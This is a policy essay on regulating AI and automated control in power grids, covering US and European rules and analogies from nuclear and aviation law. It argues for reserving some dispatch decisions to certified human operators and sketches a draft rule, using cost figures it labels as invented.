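According to Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026), an overview for power generators, no US state utility commission had specifically addressed AI in utility operations by August 2026. Only Arizona's commission had opened an examination, with questions about companies' use of AI in forecasting, procurement and planning.

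NERC's standards apply whether or not a company uses AI, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission enforces them. They include cybersecurity standards that control who may access critical systems and how companies change those systems. Mondaq points out that the cybersecurity standards may be hard to meet if an AI model changes frequently or runs with little human oversight. A security rule could therefore slow automation even if it doesn't mention automation. It is less clear whether a company faces the same penalty for a violation caused by a program as for one caused by an employee.

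On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered electricity, gas and water utilities to list every use of AI in their operations within 60 days and to disclose their policies for it, as reported in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. The commission will compare those policies with commonly accepted AI governance frameworks. Its concerns include invented output, bias, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness". Utilities must then report twice a year, and the commission will use the reports to decide what further regulation it needs, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026).

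The order does not restrict any uses of AI, but a regulator would struggle to limit uses it does not know about. The order may also cover some systems that the EU's AI Act does not. It describes an AI system as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have defined. The wording quoted by Utility Dive does not mention inference, so a New York inventory could include a conventional dispatch optimiser, which probably falls outside the European definition. Companies have so far described less dramatic uses. Con Edison, which supplies New York City, mentioned customer service, inspections and mapping.

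Connecticut may open a similar review. The state's attorney general and consumer counsel asked the utility regulator for one in October 2026, according to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026). Utilities would have to describe each AI system and its level of human oversight. If regulators published the answers in a comparable form, they would provide the still-missing count of automated control rooms.

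Other authorities have given non-binding advice. Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, published guidance on the ethical use of AI in May 2025. In December 2025, the American cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in several countries issued principles for AI in operational technology, the equipment and software that control physical processes. The agencies advise companies to keep people involved in decisions and to prepare for the AI to fail. The International Society of Automation (2025) came closer to proposing a limit. Its briefing on American infrastructure, mainly energy, offers regulators "bright-line criteria" for acceptable uses of AI in industrial control systems.

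| Rule or document | Binding? | Effect on automation |
|---|---|---|
| EU grid code for emergencies | Yes | Requires automatic load shedding; makes frequency controllers give way to certain manual instructions |
| PRC-006 in North America | Yes | Requires automatic load shedding |
| PER-003 and TOP-001 in North America | Yes | Require certified people on shift and a company that acts |
| New York order | Yes | Requires reports |
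| Connecticut petition | No | Would lead to reports if the regulator agrees |
| Guidance from Ofgem, CISA and its partners | No | Recommends good practice |
| International Society of Automation briefing | No | Proposes criteria for acceptable uses |

### Limits in other fields

Some laws require a person to make certain decisions. Under the EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024, only a human may decide to suspend or close a platform worker's account. A delivery company's software may flag a courier for suspected fraud, but somebody at the company has to decide whether to suspend or close the account. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

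Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives individuals a right to object to decisions based solely on automated processing. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on them, as when a bank's software refuses a loan. The right has exceptions, including explicit consent.

Article 22 would do little on a grid. It protects the person whose data a program uses, so control room operators cannot invoke it to keep making decisions themselves, and a relay that disconnects a whole district does not process data about anyone who lives there. The Platform Work Directive is a better model. When supply is short for an afternoon and a company has to disconnect one area after another, a person usually has time to decide which area goes first. The European grid code calls this manual disconnection, but the article that governs it does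 not expressly prohibit a program from making the choice, and legislators could add that prohibition.

Other laws reserve controls for licensed staff. The American nuclear rule 10 CFR 50.54(i) prohibits a plant's owner from letting anyone but a licensed operator handle the reactor's controls, with limited exceptions such as supervised trainees. Automatic systems can still shut the reactor down in an emergency. A similar rule for grids could require a certified operator to approve particular instructions. North American control rooms already have certified staff, so regulators would only need to specify which instructions require approval.

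A few laws let people break rules in an emergency. Under the US aviation rule 14 CFR 91.3, the pilot in command has final authority over the aircraft and may deviate from the rules of the same part as far as an emergency requires. For example, a pilot with smoke in the cabin can exceed a speed limit to land sooner. The aviation authority can ask for a written report afterwards. 10 CFR 50.54(x) lets a nuclear plant depart from its licence conditions if the public needs immediate protection and no action within those conditions would obviously provide it. A senior operator must approve the departure first.

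These emergency rights protect people from legal penalties, but they do not ensure that a machine carries out a person's commands. 14 CFR 91.3 does not help a pilot whose aircraft's computer does not respond to their input, and a control room operator with the same legal right could still have a reject button that does not work. On a grid, such a right would be most useful to someone who has to disconnect part of a city before it is certain that a blackout is coming. It would complement a rule that reserves decisions for people, but could not replace one.

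### The argument for a limit

Niet and colleagues expected guidelines on automation and security to protect human freedom, help system operators enforce security measures and legitimise the safe use of AI. Their one concrete example, that flexible assets should meet security standards before anyone connects them to the grid, would not limit automation. To defend a limit, one would need roughly four premises:

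1. People sometimes need to deviate from a program's path.
2. Automation takes away their ability to do so.
3. Companies under commercial pressure will not preserve that ability by themselves.
4. A rule could preserve it.

The first premise is true for decisions that leave people enough time. Someone who hears on the radio about a canoe race below a dam has information that the dispatch program lacks, and a program that an attacker has altered will not correct itself. Grid organisations do get attacked. ENTSO-E confirmed in 2020 that intruders had entered its office network, though this did not amount to control of a power plant. Niet and colleagues observe that a stop button cannot prevent a security breach and helps only after one. That is a fair criticism of the button as a security measure, but it also shows why somebody must be able to work without the program once it has stopped.

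The first premise faces a strong objection when events take only seconds, because people can't act that fast. During the last 27 seconds of the collapse in Spain and Portugal, a right to deviate was useless. Deviating can also make things worse, as it did when the analyst near Ohio switched off an automatic program and forgot to restart it. Nobody has published a record of how often operators who overrule a grid program improve on it. The premise therefore supports preserving the ability to deviate where operators have minutes to use it, but it doesn't establish how often they should.

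The second premise is not true in general. Nordic control room operators can still suspend bids and activate reserves directly, though they may gradually lose the skill to do so well, as Bainbridge warned.

Lost skill is also an argument against a limit. If operators no longer understand the grid well enough to dispatch it, making them approve a program's instructions adds delay and perhaps errors. A limit that required operators to approve instructions but not to practise dispatching the grid themselves would eventually produce this situation. A regulator can repeal an unnecessary limit within months, but a company whose operators have lost their skills may need years to rebuild them. This favours introducing a limit while people who have done the work by hand are still on shift.

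For the third premise, the best argument is that a company pays for its staff's ability to deviate, while other people receive most of the benefit. Suppose this ability costs a company €1.4 million a year and lowers the annual chance of a major blackout from 2% to 1.9%. The blackout would cost the country €3 billion, of which the company would pay €50 million. (All the figures are invented.) The annual gain is then:

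- for the country: 0.001 × €3 billion = €3 million
- for the company: 0.001 × €50 million = €50,000

The country should want the company to spend the €1.4 million, but a company that considers only its own accounts will not.

System operators, however, are unusual companies, because many are monopolies whose regulators set their income, and their main job is to keep the grid running. TenneT gave its operators a choice of plans without a law that required it, RTE's engineers rejected a fully autonomous grid, and NESO added a battery dispatcher to every shift. Some power producers, as Mondaq notes, pay penalties if they fail to deliver during a shortage. These penalties give them a financial reason to have somebody who can correct a program's mistake.

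The premise is more convincing for charging platforms and other companies that control flexible assets. They compete on price and sell speed and low staffing costs, and the distribution system operator may have to deal with any local overload their program causes. A limit that applied only to large system operators would therefore burden the companies that need it least.

The first objection to premise four is cost. In the invented Nordic example, the algorithm saved €2,000 in an hour compared with the operators' old method. If every hour were like that one, a rule that restored manual selection would cost 8,760 × €2,000, or about €17.5 million a year. Most of that money would be spent on having people choose among bids that differ only in price, so a limit on automation has to leave such routine work to machines.

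An operator who approves everything within seconds would satisfy a law that requires human approval. So the law also needs to specify the time, information and practice that operators get. This makes a limit on automation harder to write and more expensive to enforce, but regulators already check comparable things when they require certified staff and load-shedding plans tested in simulation.

### Niet's later view

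By 2025, Niet had moved away from the demand for a limit. Cursor, her university's news site, interviewed her about her doctoral thesis in *Responsible use of AI in the electricity market*. She said that technologies develop so quickly that "trying to contain them makes little sense". She proposed basing regulation on values that society shares, so that regulators could reject an AI system for not contributing to a reliable energy supply, whatever technique it used.

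Her objection is strong against rules that name a technology. A ban on neural networks in dispatch would not cover other kinds of learned policy, and if carelessly drafted, it would also prohibit harmless forecasting tools. European legislators had a similar problem with the list of techniques in their 2021 proposal and later replaced the list.

That objection has less force against a limit on particular decisions. The rule "A person must decide which district loses power" means the same whether the alternative is a spreadsheet or a neural network, and it will still make sense after both have been replaced. The American nuclear rule likewise restricts who may handle the controls and leaves their design to engineers.

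A values test also misses the danger described in the 2021 paper. Suppose a dispatch program supplies power more reliably than any human team, but nobody can override it. It contributes to a reliable energy system, so the test gives no reason to reject it. The interview lists affordability, equality and fairness among Niet's core values but does not mention autonomy. If autonomy is not a core value, losing it counts only when something else goes wrong. People who care only about the power supply should probably accept that result, but accepting it means abandoning the idea that automation can be a risk in itself.

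Niet's research also shows how hard it is to enforce values. The companies and authorities she studied rarely called a value unimportant, but they disagreed about which values should take priority and widened or narrowed their meanings to suit themselves. "Sustainability", for instance, can mean lower carbon emissions alone or include social effects. According to Cursor, she warned that someone can formally meet a requirement without protecting the value behind it. Similarly, a supplier could point to a stop button as proof of "human control" without giving people meaningful control.

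Her proposal works better as a way to choose limits than as a substitute for them. Relays must act without approval to keep the grid reliable, and fairness is a reason to make a person answerable for the order in which districts lose power. Once legislators have made such judgements, a company needs a rule it can apply at any hour, and "contribute to a fair energy system" is too vague for deciding whether to let the program proceed.

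### What a workable limit might say

A grid code would be a better place for a limit than the AI Act, because it covers conventional optimisers and the regulators who enforce it know how grids work. The thresholds below are invented, but a rule could read roughly as follows:

1. **Reserved actions.** A program may prepare and recommend the following, but a certified control room operator must approve them: disconnecting customers; changing output by more than 300 megawatts beyond the need that an operator has accepted for that quarter hour; and raising a line's safety limit.
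2. **Exemption for speed.** Relays and other devices may act alone if a person could not respond in time. The company has to list them, show why each one needs the exemption and cap what it can do.
3. **Time.** The operator must have as long as four out of five operators needed in drills to judge a similar case. If the time runs out, the program follows a fallback that the company has tested.
4. **Suspension.** The operator may pause any program, or exclude any plant from it, and explain afterwards. The company may not punish a reasonable decision that turns out badly.
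5. **Practice.** Every operator regularly handles the reserved actions in a simulator without the program, and the company sends the results to the regulator.
6. **Scope.** The rule covers every company that can control more than 100 megawatts, whether or not its software counts as AI.

The words "beyond the need that an operator has accepted" keep the rule from undoing the Nordic market. Suppose an operator accepts a forecast shortage of 800 megawatts. The algorithm may then choose all the bids to cover it without further approval. If faulty meters raise the figure to 1,400 megawatts before the next run, the additional 600 exceed the threshold and a person must review them. Someone who knows the grid decides whether the need is real, and the algorithm finds the cheapest way to meet it.

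The fourth provision covers small actions with large consequences. Starting the dam might add only 50 megawatts, far below the threshold, but an operator who hears about the canoe race can exclude that action at once. The sixth provision would apply to a platform with 15,000 car chargers of 7 kilowatts each, a total of 105 megawatts. Such a platform may have no oversight duties under the AI Act.

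A fallback is necessary because inaction can be dangerous. If an overloaded line will disconnect in 15 minutes and the operator is dealing with another alarm, a program that waits for approval will lose the line. It could instead make a series of changes that people can reverse, each below the threshold. This gives the program some power to act without approval, which a company could abuse by splitting every large action into small ones. The rule would therefore need to add up the changes made over the quarter hour and allow the exception only when a line or the frequency is close to its limit.

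The €1.4 million assumed earlier could be made up of these annual costs:

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One more desk, staffed day and night | 8,760 hours ÷ 1,600 hours per person ≈ 6 people × €100,000 | €600,000 |
| Delay while operators judge reserved actions | 200 actions × 300 megawatts × 1/6 hour × €60 | €600,000 |
| Simulator practice | 30 operators × 12 days × 8 hours × €60 | about €173,000 |

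At that price, the limit pays for itself if it prevents one €3 billion blackout in about 2,100 years. But if waiting for approval caused one additional blackout in the same period, the benefit would be gone. No company could detect so small a change in either risk from its own records.

Drills with faulty instructions could give better evidence if they also included sound instructions that need a quick answer. A regulator might let a few companies try the rule for three years and compare how many faulty instructions their operators stopped with how many sound ones they delayed too long. The delays may turn out to be the larger problem for some of the reserved actions, which should then return to automatic control.
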